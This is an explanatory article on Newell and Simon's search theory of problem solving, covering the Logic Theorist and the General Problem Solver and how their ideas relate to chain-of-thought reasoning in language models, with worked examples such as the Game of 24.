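# Newell and Simon's models of human problem solving and their return in research on language model reasoning

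## What the early models set out to explain

Newell and Simon's theory of human problem solving treats thinking as a search. A person who does not know the answer to a problem tries possible steps, follows up the ones that look promising and drops the rest. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the theory from 1955, at first with the programmer J. C. Shaw. They expressed it as computer programs that solved problems, a form new to psychology, and compared the programs' steps with what people said while solving similar problems aloud. The work helped found both cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence. Since 2022 researchers have taken it up again for language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly to make the models search for answers and partly to describe the reasoning the models write out before they answer.

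The three men met at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that worked largely for the US Air Force. Newell (1927–1992) had studied physics at Stanford, where he came across George Polya, a mathematician who had written a popular book on solving problems. Simon came to RAND as a consultant. He had been studying how limits on information and calculation affect people's decisions in organizations, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, and he later won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. Shaw was a systems programmer who, with Newell, got a primitive calculator to print simulated radar maps for a study of air-defense crews. In his memoir *Allen Newell*, Simon (1997) credits those maps with persuading all three that computers could do more than arithmetic. In September 1954 Newell heard a talk about a program that learned to recognize letters,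 and he immediately committed himself to studying the mind by simulating it.

Newell and Simon wanted to know what sequence of steps takes a person from a problem to its solution. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote that a good answer would predict how a person performs on a given task, identify the processes involved, account for side effects such as sudden insight, and describe what a person "has" after learning to solve a kind of problem. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that shares its title with their later book, Simon and Newell recall that they wrote their own statement of what it would mean to explain problem solving because they found no satisfactory one in the literature.

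### The psychology before 1955

Associationism, the oldest of the available theories, held that ideas that have occurred together become linked, and that each idea leads to the one most strongly linked to it. But the same idea can lead to different thoughts depending on what a person is trying to do. Someone who sees the numbers 6 and 4 may think of 10, 24 or 2, depending on whether they mean to add, multiply or subtract. Later associationists answered that the task adds its own links, and that the sum of all the links active at that moment determines the next thought. Newell and colleagues agreed that a mechanism could do the thinking, but they rejected the picture of the brain as a passive switchboard.

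In the first decade of the twentieth century, a group of psychologists at Würzburg in Germany had studied how aims guide thought. The University of Konstanz's *The work of Narziss Ach* describes an experiment in which one of them, Narziss Ach, set habit against aim. His subjects read series of nonsense syllables aloud repeatedly until one syllable brought another to mind. They then had to do a different task with the same syllables, such as finding a rhyme. They did worse than with neutral syllables, and Ach used the size of the loss to measure the will they needed to overcome the habit. He called the force that overcomes it a "determining tendency". The experiment is good evidence that aims matter, but naming the force does not explain how an aim picks out the next thought.

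Otto Selz, who followed in Ach's footsteps, came closest to an answer. He gave people tasks such as defining taxes or saying why candles give light, and had them describe in detail how they did them. He concluded that a problem works like a form with one blank, to be filled by the thing that stands in a certain relation to the thing given. The incomplete form calls up an operation that might fill the blank and, if that fails, another. *A neglected pioneer of psychology* (2022), a history of Selz's quarrel with the Gestalt psychologists, recounts how Wilhelm Benary dismissed this account in 1923 as a "machine theory", and so no real advance on associationism. Thirty years later, its machine-like character attracted Newell and colleagues, who went through Selz's ideas point by point and found a counterpart for each in their first program, the Logic Theorist. They added that the program made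 exact what Selz had left vague.

The Gestalt psychologists thought that solving a hard problem means coming to see it differently. *Problem Solving* (Öllinger and Goel, 2010) reviews the classic cases. Wolfgang Köhler watched a chimpanzee named Sultan join two sticks together to fish for a banana he could not reach. Max Wertheimer asked people for the area of a triangle with two equal sides of length s and a right angle between them. Most people would look for its base and height, but turning the triangle makes it easy to see that it is half a square, so its area is s × s ÷ 2. Karl Duncker asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also kill healthy tissue. The answer is to send in several weak rays from different sides so that they meet at the tumor. Duncker had people think aloud as they worked, and drew their proposals as a branching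 tree, with the task at the top and increasingly specific attempts below.

Habit could also keep people from seeing a problem in a new way. Abraham Luchins gave people three jugs, holding 21, 127 and 3 units, and asked them to measure out 100. They had to fill the largest jug, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice. After several similar problems, he gave them jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. People kept using the long method, which still worked, although they could simply subtract 3 from 23. A control group without the practice used the short method.

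These findings have lasted better than the Gestalt theory behind them. Saying that a solver "restructures" a problem describes the result, but not what the solver does in the seconds before seeing the problem differently. Öllinger and Goel, who want psychologists to give the Gestalt school more credit, concede that its language was sometimes vague and hard to formalize. They also point out that Duncker's tree of paths from problem to solution looks much like what Newell and Simon later drew.

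In the United States, the behaviorists rejected most of this as a subject for psychology. They wanted to study what an observer can record, and they distrusted explanations that appealed to hidden events in the mind. Edward Tolman did attribute goals to his laboratory rats, but he could not say how the goals led to movement, and Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman had left the rat buried in thought. Simon and Newell agreed that vague mental entities deserved suspicion, but they replied that a program cannot contain a vague step, because it would not run. A theory written as a program can therefore refer to memory and goals inside the head without relying on anything mysterious, though it can still be false.

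The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a student of Selz, published the richest records of skilled thinking in a 1946 book on chess players, which Simon learned Dutch to read. De Groot had players of different strength think aloud while they chose a move. World-class players did not consider many more moves than good amateurs, but they found the strong moves much sooner. In one comparison, Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In *Expertise in Complex Decision Making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated the study with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and International Masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the older studies, but Connors and colleagues found that de Groot's overall conclusions held. His result makes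 it harder to explain thinking as search, because it suggests that much of a master's skill lies in knowing where to look, and de Groot could not specify how a master does that.

### A small search: the Game of 24

The Game of 24, a number puzzle that researchers later used to test language models, shows what Newell and Simon meant by search. The player must combine four given numbers to make 24, using each number exactly once and any of the four arithmetic operations. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

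A *state* is a description of the problem at one moment. Anderson (1993), a psychologist who built on the theory, calls it probably the most basic term in Newell and Simon's account. Here a state is the set of numbers still available, and the player starts with 4, 9, 10, 13. An *operator* is a permitted action that turns one state into another. In this game, an operator replaces two of the numbers with the result of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them. Subtracting 9 from 13, for example, leads to the state 4, 4, 10. The *goal* is a state that contains only the number 24. *Search* means trying operators, one after another, to find a path from the starting state to the goal. A player who begins with 4 + 9 has 10, 13 and 13 left. No combination of those makes 24, so the player has to *backtrack*, that is, return to an earlier state and try something else.

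It is easy to count the whole search. The player can choose two numbers out of four in 6 ways. Each pair allows 6 results, because the order matters in subtraction and division (10 − 4 and 4 − 10, 10 ÷ 4 and 4 ÷ 10) and makes no difference in addition and multiplication. That gives 36 possible first moves. With three numbers left there are 3 pairs and so 18 moves, and with two numbers left there are 6. Altogether:

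36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences.

This is an upper limit, since different sequences can reach the same state and a few involve dividing by zero. A computer can run through them in an instant. A person doing one calculation a second would need over an hour, but players take less than that.

They use *heuristics*, rules that narrow a search without guaranteeing a solution. A common one in this game is to look for factors of 24. Suppose a player splits the four given numbers into two pairs and tries to make a whole number from each, so that the two results multiply to 24. Then a first move is worth following only if it produces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24, and four of the 36 possible first moves do.

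| First move | What the other two numbers must make | Can they? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, from 9 and 13 | Yes: 13 − 9 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 6, from 4 and 10 | Yes: 10 − 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 8, from 4 and 9 | No |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 24, from 4 and 13 | No |

After each of these four first moves, the player has 6 ways to combine the other two numbers, and the last move has to be the multiplication. That leaves 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 of the 3,888 sequences, and two of them succeed. The player still has to look over the 36 first moves to find the four, but that is a tiny fraction of the work of trying every sequence.

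The rule excludes a valid solution, (9 − (13 − 10)) × 4, because that solution does not split the numbers into two pairs. It also fails on 1, 1, 11 and 11, although simply adding the four numbers solves that puzzle.

Nobody can solve larger problems without such rules. Simon and Newell estimated the number of possibilities in a brute-force search for the Logic Theorist's proofs at ten raised to a power in the hundreds or thousands. They also thought that heuristics explained much of what seemed mysterious about insight. To an onlooker, a player who thinks of 6 × 4 straight away seems to understand the puzzle, while one who tries sums at random seems not to. On Newell and colleagues' account, both are searching, but the first has a better way of choosing what to try. This account works well for the Game of 24 but is less convincing for Wertheimer's triangle, where the solver starts to see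 a different figure, with different steps to take, rather than choosing better among the same steps.

### Language models and their written steps

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to continue text. It reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*.

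The Game of 24 is harder than it looks for a language model because the model writes one token at a time. If it has to give its formula immediately, it must commit to the opening, say "(10 −", before writing any working, so any working has to happen inside the network. In 2022 researchers found that models did much better on multi-step problems when prompted to reason step by step first. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are its *chain of thought*. In this puzzle they might include "13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10". In Newell and Simon's terms, that line gives an operator and the state it leads to. The model's own text becomes part of its input, so the line can influence everything the model writes after it.

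A chain of thought need not involve much search, though. Marjanović and colleagues observe that an ordinary language model often follows a single approach to the end and has no way back if that approach fails. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training makes the kind of text that earned a high score more likely. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model to show how much this could achieve, but OpenAI kept its chains of thought hidden. DeepSeek then released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, with the full text open to anyone. The full text for one problem is called a *reasoning trace*.

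DeepSeek first built a trial version, R1-Zero, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, without showing it how to reason. During training, its responses grew longer, its results improved, and it began to go back over what it had written, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Its traces were also hard to read and switched between languages, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples that human annotators had corrected and a reward for keeping to one language. R1's traces are therefore partly shaped by human editing.

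Newell and Simon's theory was about steps that each last a fraction of a second, and researchers can learn almost nothing about those steps from an answer alone. So Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud, and the transcript of what a person says, the *protocol*, became their main evidence. Marjanović and colleagues read reasoning traces in much the same spirit, though they say explicitly that they do not assume the traces resemble human thoughts. In both cases, the researcher has to infer from a record of intermediate steps how the solver got to the answer. Newell and colleagues noted in 1958 that this inference was easy for their own program, because they knew exactly how its printed steps corresponded to its inner workings. They had no such knowledge of the people they studied, and readers of a language model's reasoning trace don't have it either.

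## The Logic Theorist, 1955 to 1958

Newell, Shaw and Simon first wanted to write a chess program, but the computers of 1955 had too little memory, so they looked for something simpler. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) recounts that they tried geometry and then settled on logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a small set of logical axioms. Its second chapter proves some sixty elementary theorems, and they wrote the Logic Theorist to find proofs of those theorems. Simon carried out the program's instructions by hand on 15 December 1955. It produced its first proof on a computer, RAND's JOHNNIAC, on 9 August 1956.

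### Working backward from the theorem

The theorems belong to propositional logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "not", "or" and "implies". A letter stands for any statement. Whitehead and Russell define "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The examples below need only two of their five axioms, "(A or A) implies A" and "B implies (A or B)".

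A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The Logic Theorist had four such rules.

| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Put any expression in place of a letter, provided it goes in everywhere the letter occurs |
| Replacement | Exchange "A implies B" for "not-A or B", or the other way round |
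| Detachment | From A and "A implies B", write down B |
| Chaining | From "A implies B" and "B implies C", write down "A implies C" |

Like the rules of chess, the rules of inference determine which moves are legal but not which are good. Someone who applied them to the axioms at random could write down true statements forever without reaching the one they wanted. The program therefore started from the theorem and used four methods to look for something that would lead to it.

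The substitution method looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the desired expression when its letters and connectives are replaced. If it finds one, the proof is finished. The detachment method looks for a theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is the expression to be proved, and makes A the new subgoal, since proving A would then prove B. Forward chaining applies when the goal has the form "a implies c". It looks for a theorem "a implies b" and makes "b implies c" the subgoal. Backward chaining applies to the same kind of goal, but looks for a theorem "b implies c" and makes "a implies b" the subgoal. The program kept a list of subgoals and applied all four methods to each, always trying substitution first. It also recorded which subgoals had failed so that it would not try them again.

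Theorem 2.01, the first that the JOHNNIAC proved, is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". In words, a statement that implies its own negation is false. The substitution method needs an axiom to compare it with, and the program chose candidates by a rough test of similarity, based on features such as the number of different letters in an expression and the number of places they fill. The axiom "(A or A) implies A" looks promising on that test. Like the theorem, it contains a single letter, which occurs twice to the left of the main "implies" and once to the right. The program then has to make the two expressions identical:

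1. The left side of the theorem is "p implies not-p" and the left side of the axiom is "A or A". The connectives differ, but by definition "p implies not-p" is the same as "not-p or not-p".
2. "Not-p or not-p" matches "A or A" if A is not-p.
3. The right side of the theorem is not-p, and the right side of the axiom is A, so the same choice works there too.

Written out in the usual order, the proof has three lines:

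- (A or A) implies A (axiom)
- (not-p or not-p) implies not-p (substituting not-p for A)
- (p implies not-p) implies not-p (replacing "or" by its equivalent)

The theorem determines what to put in place of A, so the program does not have to guess. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) rebuilt a 1963 version of the program, which found the same proof after one subgoal and two attempts at substitution.

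Other theorems took several attempts, as in the search for a proof of "p implies p" that Newell and colleagues described. Substitution failed because no stored theorem was similar enough. Detachment then found the theorem "p implies (q or p)". With not-p in place of q, this becomes "p implies (not-p or p)", which is the same as "p implies (p implies p)". The goal would therefore follow if p could be proved, but p is an arbitrary statement and cannot be proved. Later the program tried forward chaining with "p implies (p or p)", which left "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and that is an axiom. The JOHNNIAC could print all these attempts, including the useless ones, and Newell and colleagues proposed to compare the printout with what a person says while thinking aloud.

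### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Newell and colleagues stored the axioms in the machine and presented the first 52 theorems of the chapter in the book's order. The program could use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose steeply with each additional step in the proof.

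They then erased everything the program had proved and asked it to prove theorem 2.12 alone, "p implies not-not-p". The program had proved it in about ten seconds the first time, but now it failed.

In the third experiment they gave the program the axioms and one earlier theorem as a hint, theorem 2.03, which is "(p implies not-q) implies (q implies not-p)". The program proved 2.12 in fifteen minutes, in three steps instead of one. In the first experiment it could use all the theorems before 2.12, including 2.11, "p or not-p". Substituting not-p for p in 2.11 gives "not-p or not-not-p", which is 2.12 by definition. Without 2.11, the hint made a longer proof possible. Substituting not-p for p and p for q in 2.03 gives "(not-p implies not-p) implies (p implies not-not-p)". Detachment leaves "not-p implies not-p" to prove, chaining reduces that to "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p", and substitution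 in the first axiom proves it.

Extra theorems could also get in the way. The program took about 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because it explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and theorem 2.16. Newell and colleagues compared this with Luchins's water jug experiments, but the resemblance is loose. Luchins's subjects stuck to one familiar method, whereas the program had too many possibilities to search.

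### A program as a theory

Newell and colleagues offered the Logic Theorist as a theory of how people solve such problems, without claiming that the brain is built like a computer. A theory of this kind specifies a set of memories, simple processes that work on their contents, and exact rules for combining the processes. Anyone can work out the resulting behavior by hand, but a computer does it faster. They compared a program to the differential equation that describes an electrical circuit, which doesn't need to look like the circuit as long as it predicts how the circuit behaves.

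The predictions are unusually detailed for psychology. A program predicts which problems in a series a solver will get right, and how long each will take relative to the others. But it describes only one solver on one kind of task. Newell and colleagues accepted this limit and said that a general theory would have to come from similarities between the programs of different people, and between the programs one person uses for logic and for chess.

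Newell and colleagues' main evidence that the program resembled a person was that it found proofs. Its processes were therefore sufficient for finding proofs, and no one had shown as much for the processes proposed by rival theories of thinking. The obvious objection to this sufficiency argument is that two things can produce the same result in different ways. A pocket calculator and a child can both multiply 7 by 8 and get 56, but no one concludes that the child works like the calculator. Newell and colleagues knew the objection as the maxim that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They replied that a completely specified mechanism that does the job is still strong evidence for the theory containing it, particularly when the mechanisms in competing theories cannot be shown to do the job at all.

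This was a good reply to the psychology of the time, because no one could have built a theorem prover out of Ach's "determining tendency". But the reply holds only if no other mechanism works. Newell and colleagues considered only exhaustive searches as alternatives, and they estimated that the best one they had devised would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove what the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

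The logician Hao Wang described a better alternative in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program that proved the same 52 theorems on an IBM 704 in under five minutes, most of it spent reading input and printing output. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that an exhaustive search for a proof of theorem 2.45 would take thousands of years. The Logic Theorist proved it in twelve minutes, and Wang's program took about three seconds. The Logic Theorist had stopped without a proof of theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes, and Wang's program proved it in about six seconds.

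It did this without heuristics. In effect, the method works out what would have to be true for a theorem to be false. Theorem 2.45 is "not-(p or q) implies not-p". For it to be false, "not-(p or q)" would have to be true and "not-p" false, which makes "p or q" false and p true. But "p or q" can only be false if p is false, so p would have to be both true and false. That is impossible, so the theorem holds. Each step removes one connective by a fixed rule, so the program never has to choose between paths and cannot take a wrong one.

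Wang complained that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made heuristics look good by comparing them with "a particularly inefficient algorithm". He was right about the estimate, but it is less clear whether his program did the same job as theirs. Newell, Shaw and Simon had ruled out mechanical checks such as truth tables, which test every combination of true and false, because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. The logician Martin Davis pointed out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011) that Wang's program did not produce proofs in Whitehead and Russell's style either. Wang could not see why his program's proofs should count for less.

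That dispute hardly matters for psychology. Wang's program could also prove the theorems, and he did not offer it as an account of how people think. So success at proving theorems cannot be what makes the Logic Theorist a good theory of people, although Newell and colleagues listed it as their first and perhaps most important evidence. The program's difficulties are better evidence. It needed intermediate results to build on, did better with a hint, and followed lines of search that led nowhere, whereas Wang's program needed only the statement of the theorem.

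Even this evidence is fairly weak. Any program that reuses earlier results will do better when it has more useful ones, however it works inside. Newell and colleagues wrote that the effects of order and hints were easy to reproduce with people in the laboratory, but they reported no such experiment. They acknowledged that they had built the program to prove theorems, believing it would have to use many of the processes people use, and had not fitted it to human data. They had also taken no particular care to make its simplest operations correspond to simple operations in the mind. This especially weakens the detailed predictions, because the time the program takes on a problem depends on those operations.

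### Running the program again

In November 2026 Moews and Shrager (2026), in a longer paper also called *Executable Archaeology*, reported running the 1956 version of the program, probably for the first time on any machine. Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students had earlier executed it by acting out its parts. Moews found that the published instructions used several operations without defining them. One routine could keep replacing a letter forever with an expression that contained the same letter. The program could also detect that a proof existed but could not print it.

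Simon and Newell replied to the behaviorists that a program cannot contain a vague step, because it would not run. That is true of the version on the JOHNNIAC, but the 1956 listing did have vague steps, and the people who carried it out by hand may well have filled them in without noticing.

Once repaired, the 1956 version proved 40 of the 52 theorems, compared with the 38 that Newell and colleagues had reported. The 1963 version proved 33 correctly, and also produced a proof of theorem 2.13, which the original program could not have proved, because its chaining rule was faulty. The JOHNNIAC program had proved theorem 2.17, which neither of the other two did. Newell, Shaw and Simon seem never to have published the time and memory limits at which their program gave up, so no one can say how much of the difference is due to them.

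Moews and Shrager also let the program use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove. They understood the 1957 report on the JOHNNIAC experiments to describe the same procedure, but in the 1958 paper, Newell and colleagues mention only theorems the program had proved. If the original experiments followed the procedure Moews and Shrager used, some of the theorems the program used in later proofs had been proved by Whitehead and Russell but not by the program.

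None of this is serious for a piece of engineering, and the program later found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia*. Simon showed it to Russell, who was delighted. A working paper of January 1958 on the improved proof lists "L. T." as its first author. The variation in the totals is a problem for a theory of human thinking, however. Details such as a memory limit on the JOHNNIAC or a slip in a chaining rule affected which theorems the program proved, and nobody supposed that they described anything in the human mind. A psychologist has to compare a program's steps with a person's steps on the same problems to find out which parts of the program belong to the theory.

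Newell and Simon were already comparing the program with people. Other researchers had given people logic problems, but these were somewhat different from the program's, so Newell and Simon, with Peter Houts, repeated and extended the experiments while changing the program to predict what the subjects did. According to Simon, they had people think aloud from the beginning of 1957. That summer, they got the idea of means-ends analysis, which is choosing a step because it reduces a difference between the present state and the goal, from the record of what one subject said. This method became the basis of their next program.

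## The General Problem Solver, 1957 to 1969

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program was the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They produced its first flowchart in October 1957, according to *In Pursuit of Mind*. They presented the program at a conference in Paris in June 1959, in a paper that the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed the next month.

The Logic Theorist's heuristics came largely from its authors' introspection and worked only in logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted GPS to reproduce, as closely as possible, what college students said and wrote while solving logic problems aloud. They also wanted it to work on other subjects, so they separated its core, which deals with goals and contains nothing about logic, from the definitions for each subject. These definitions specify the objects, the operators that change them and the differences between objects that matter. An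 object is a state in the sense used for the Game of 24, such as a logical expression or a chess position. They called the program general because the core stayed the same when they changed the definitions.

### Differences and the operators that reduce them

Newell, Shaw and Simon introduced means-ends analysis with an everyday example. A parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent looks for a telephone. When an obstacle prevents the parent from reducing one difference, the parent treats that obstacle as a new difference to reduce.

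The method assumes that a solver can detect such differences. It also assumes that each operator changes some features of an object and leaves others alone, so the solver can list operators under the differences they affect. Finally, it assumes that some differences are harder to remove than others, so it helps to remove the hard ones first, even if this creates new, easier ones.

GPS had three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply an operator to an object. The pseudocode below follows a diagram in *GPS Algorithm* (Rapaport, 2001).

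```
TRANSFORM a into b
    compare a with b
    if they match, the goal is achieved
    d  = the most important difference between them
    a' = REDUCE d between a and b
    TRANSFORM a' into b

REDUCE difference d between a and b
    for each operator q that the table lists under d
        a' = APPLY q to a
        if that succeeds, return a'
    fail

APPLY operator q to a
    if a fits the input form of q, return what q produces
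    d   = the most important difference between a and that input form
    a'' = REDUCE d between a and the input form
    return APPLY q to a''
```

Each procedure calls the others, so one goal can produce a long chain of subgoals. If a line of subgoals fails, GPS backtracks to an earlier goal and tries the next operator. It also evaluates each goal before working on it, and normally rejects a subgoal if its difference is no easier to reduce than the one that led to it. Without this check, the program could keep replacing a problem with an equally hard one.

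Newell, Shaw and Simon called the table in the second procedure the table of connections. For logic, it matches differences of order with a rule that swaps the two sides of an expression, and unwanted letters with a rule that drops half of an expression. They filled in the table by hand, but pointed out that a program could work it out by comparing the two sides of each rule. The definitions also included the ranking of differences. For logic, missing and unwanted letters came first, followed by the number of times a letter occurs, then connectives and "not" signs, and finally grouping and order. Any difference in a whole expression outranked every difference inside one of its parts.

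One example in the Paris paper is to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The R is at the wrong end, so GPS first swaps the two sides, which gives "(not-P implies Q) and R". Now the left part has "implies" where the goal has "or". The first rule listed for that difference doesn't apply to an expression with "implies". Making it apply would mean changing the connective, which is the problem GPS already has, so it rejects that subgoal. The next rule turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q then produces the target expression. The whole search takes 16 goals.

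### A student and the program on the same problem

In *GPS*, Newell and Simon (1961) compared the program with a person on a harder problem. They asked an engineering student to turn (R ⊃ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q) ("(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)") into ~(~Q·P) ("not-(not-Q and P)"). The transformation is valid because if P is true, the first half of the original expression makes R false and the second half then makes Q true, so P can't be true while Q is false.

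The student had a sheet of twelve rules. He thought aloud and told the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote the result on a blackboard. The problem involves these seven rules:

| Rule | What it permits |
|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange "A or B" and "B or A", and likewise for "and" |
| 2 | Exchange "A implies B" and "not-B implies not-A" |
| 5 | Exchange "A or B" and "not-(not-A and not-B)" |
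| 6 | Exchange "A implies B" and "not-A or B" |
| 7 | Exchange "A or (B and C)" and "(A or B) and (A or C)", and likewise with "and" and "or" reversed |
| 8 | From "A and B", keep either A or B |
| 12 | From "A implies B" and "B implies C", write "A implies C" |

The other five rules remove repetitions, regroup expressions, add an alternative to an expression, join two expressions with "and", and perform detachment, which the Logic Theorist also used.

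GPS printed a list of its goals as it worked, and Newell and Simon compared this trace with the opening of the student's protocol. The student called the sign for "implies" a horseshoe and the sign for "not" a tilde.

| The student | GPS |
|---|---|
| Wants to use rule 8 to get rid of one side, then decides against it because he would lose Q or P | Goals 1 to 8: tries to delete R with rule 8, keeping first the left half and then the right, and rejects both results |
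| Looks for a way to remove the horseshoes, and has rule 6 applied to both sides so that he can try rule 7 | Goals 9 to 14: tries rule 7, and uses rule 6 on the left half and then on the right to make the expression fit |
| Sees that rule 7 almost applies, but one R needs a tilde | Goals 15 and 16: tries rule 7 again and finds that the right-hand R has the wrong sign |
| Says that he should have used rule 6 only on the left, and has that done instead | Goal 17: applies rule 6 to the right half a second time |
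| Starts to apply rule 7, notices the horseshoe, scans the rules and says he is lost | Goals 18 and 19: tries rule 7, finds the wrong connective, and runs out of things to try |

GPS starts by trying to delete R because the given expression contains an R and the desired one doesn't. Rule 8, which keeps one half of the expression and drops the other, can do this. Keeping the left half leaves "R implies not-P", which lacks Q, and a missing letter is a more serious difference than an unwanted one. Keeping the right half loses P instead.

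GPS next tries rule 7, read from right to left, because it turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into an expression with one fewer A. The problem has "implies" in both places where rule 7 needs "or", so GPS applies rule 6 twice and gets "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)". Rule 7 also requires the same A in both halves, but the left has not-R and the right has R. Rule 6 would change the sign, so GPS applies it to the right half again. This restores "not-R implies Q", which has the wrong connective for rule 7.

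### What agreed and what did not

Newell and Simon expected everything the student said about the task to have a counterpart in the trace. They did not expect him to mention every step in the trace, because he could have taken some without saying so.

By this test, most of the protocol fitted. The student gave up rule 8 for the same reason as the program, and he chose rule 6 in order to use rule 7, as GPS did. Either R could have been the one with the wrong sign, but both he and GPS took it to be the one on the right. Newell and Simon attributed this to working from left to right.

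Newell and Simon listed five exceptions. GPS did not distinguish between steps taken in the head and steps written on the blackboard, although a person remembers the two differently. It had no realistic way of searching the rule sheet, so nothing in the trace matched the moment when the student could not find a rule and then did. The student dealt with both halves of the expression together, while GPS took them one at a time. Two of the student's remarks had no counterpart in the trace. One was that the expression looked too complicated to work with at first, an omission they considered minor.

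Newell and Simon took the student's other remark, that he should have used rule 6 only on the left, more seriously. The student and GPS had reached the same expression, but GPS got there by applying another rule, while he went back and corrected an earlier step. GPS did not review its earlier steps. Newell and Simon suggested that it might need some continuous hindsight about its own actions.

From this comparison, Newell and Simon concluded that the free behavior of a reasonably intelligent person follows from a complex but finite set of laws. They acknowledged that they had shown this only for small fragments of behavior. The fragment in this comparison came from one student working on the beginning of one problem, and they themselves decided which of his sentences corresponded to which goals. They had also built GPS to match students' protocols, so a close fit is less impressive than it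 would be for a program designed without such records. A stronger test would have been to compare the same program, unchanged, with new people on new problems. The comparison also assumes that the student's words were a fair record of his thinking, which later psychologists disputed.

Still, this is much better evidence than the Logic Theorist's success at finding proofs, which Wang's program had surpassed. Getting a program to consider the same rules as a person in nearly the same order, and reject them for the same reasons, is much harder than getting it to find proofs. The comparison also exposed specific faults, such as the program's lack of hindsight, that a count of solved problems would not have revealed.

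### Planning

Both the student and GPS had rejected the right first move. The Paris paper includes a solution to this very problem, and it begins by applying rule 8 twice:

1. Keep the left half: R implies not-P (rule 8).
2. Go back and keep the right half: not-R implies Q (rule 8).
3. Turn the second result around: not-Q implies R (rule 2).
4. Chain the third and first lines: not-Q implies not-P (rule 12).
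5. Replace "implies": Q or not-P (rule 6).
6. Replace "or": not-(not-Q and P) (rule 5).

Each half is missing a letter that appears in the goal, so each looks like a step backward. But rule 12 can combine the two halves and drop the R. Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, and it went wrong here because a good move made the expression look less like the goal.

GPS found this solution with a second method, planning. It rewrote the problem in a shorthand that leaves out the connectives, the "not" signs and the order of the letters. The starting expression became (PR)(QR) and the desired one (PQ). GPS rewrote the rules the same way, and several, including rules 1, 2, 5 and 6, disappeared because they change only what the shorthand omits. In the shorthand, the solution has three steps: take (PR), take (QR), and combine them into (PQ). GPS then returned to the full problem and used means-ends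 analysis to fill in the details.

A plan can fail when the program puts the details back. In this example, the first plan GPS found, which used rules 8, 11 and 12, failed, so the program tried the second. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought the method was worth the wasted effort because the amount of search grows exponentially with the length of a solution. With ten choices at each step, a solver may have to search up to a million sequences to find a six-step solution, but at most 2,000 to solve two separate three-step problems.

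The idea came from the protocols. Students would briefly ignore the details of a rule while they judged whether it might be useful, then go back and fill them in. But according to *In Pursuit of Mind*, they switched between the two levels more freely than GPS did.

### Eleven kinds of task

The Paris paper also gave GPS definitions for trigonometry. Using the same three goal types, the program took 33 goals to show that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. A student who has done a few such problems knows to turn everything into sines and cosines first. GPS roughly did this, but only because it kept finding one unwanted function after another. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that GPS would have to learn such rules for each subject. They also had some hope that it might manage everyday common-sense thinking.

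George Ernst, a doctoral student at Carnegie, tested how far the generality went. His 1966 thesis became a book, Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, which describes the program's work on eleven kinds of task. Seven of them show how varied the definitions had to be:

| Task | State | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals: get both groups across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank | Who is on each bank, and where the boat is | Boat trips |
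| Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Which peg each disk is on | Moving a disk |
| Monkey and bananas: reach fruit hanging from the ceiling | Where the monkey and the box are, and what the monkey is holding | Walking, pushing the box, climbing, grasping |
| Water jugs: measure out a given amount | How much water is in each jug | Filling, emptying and pouring |
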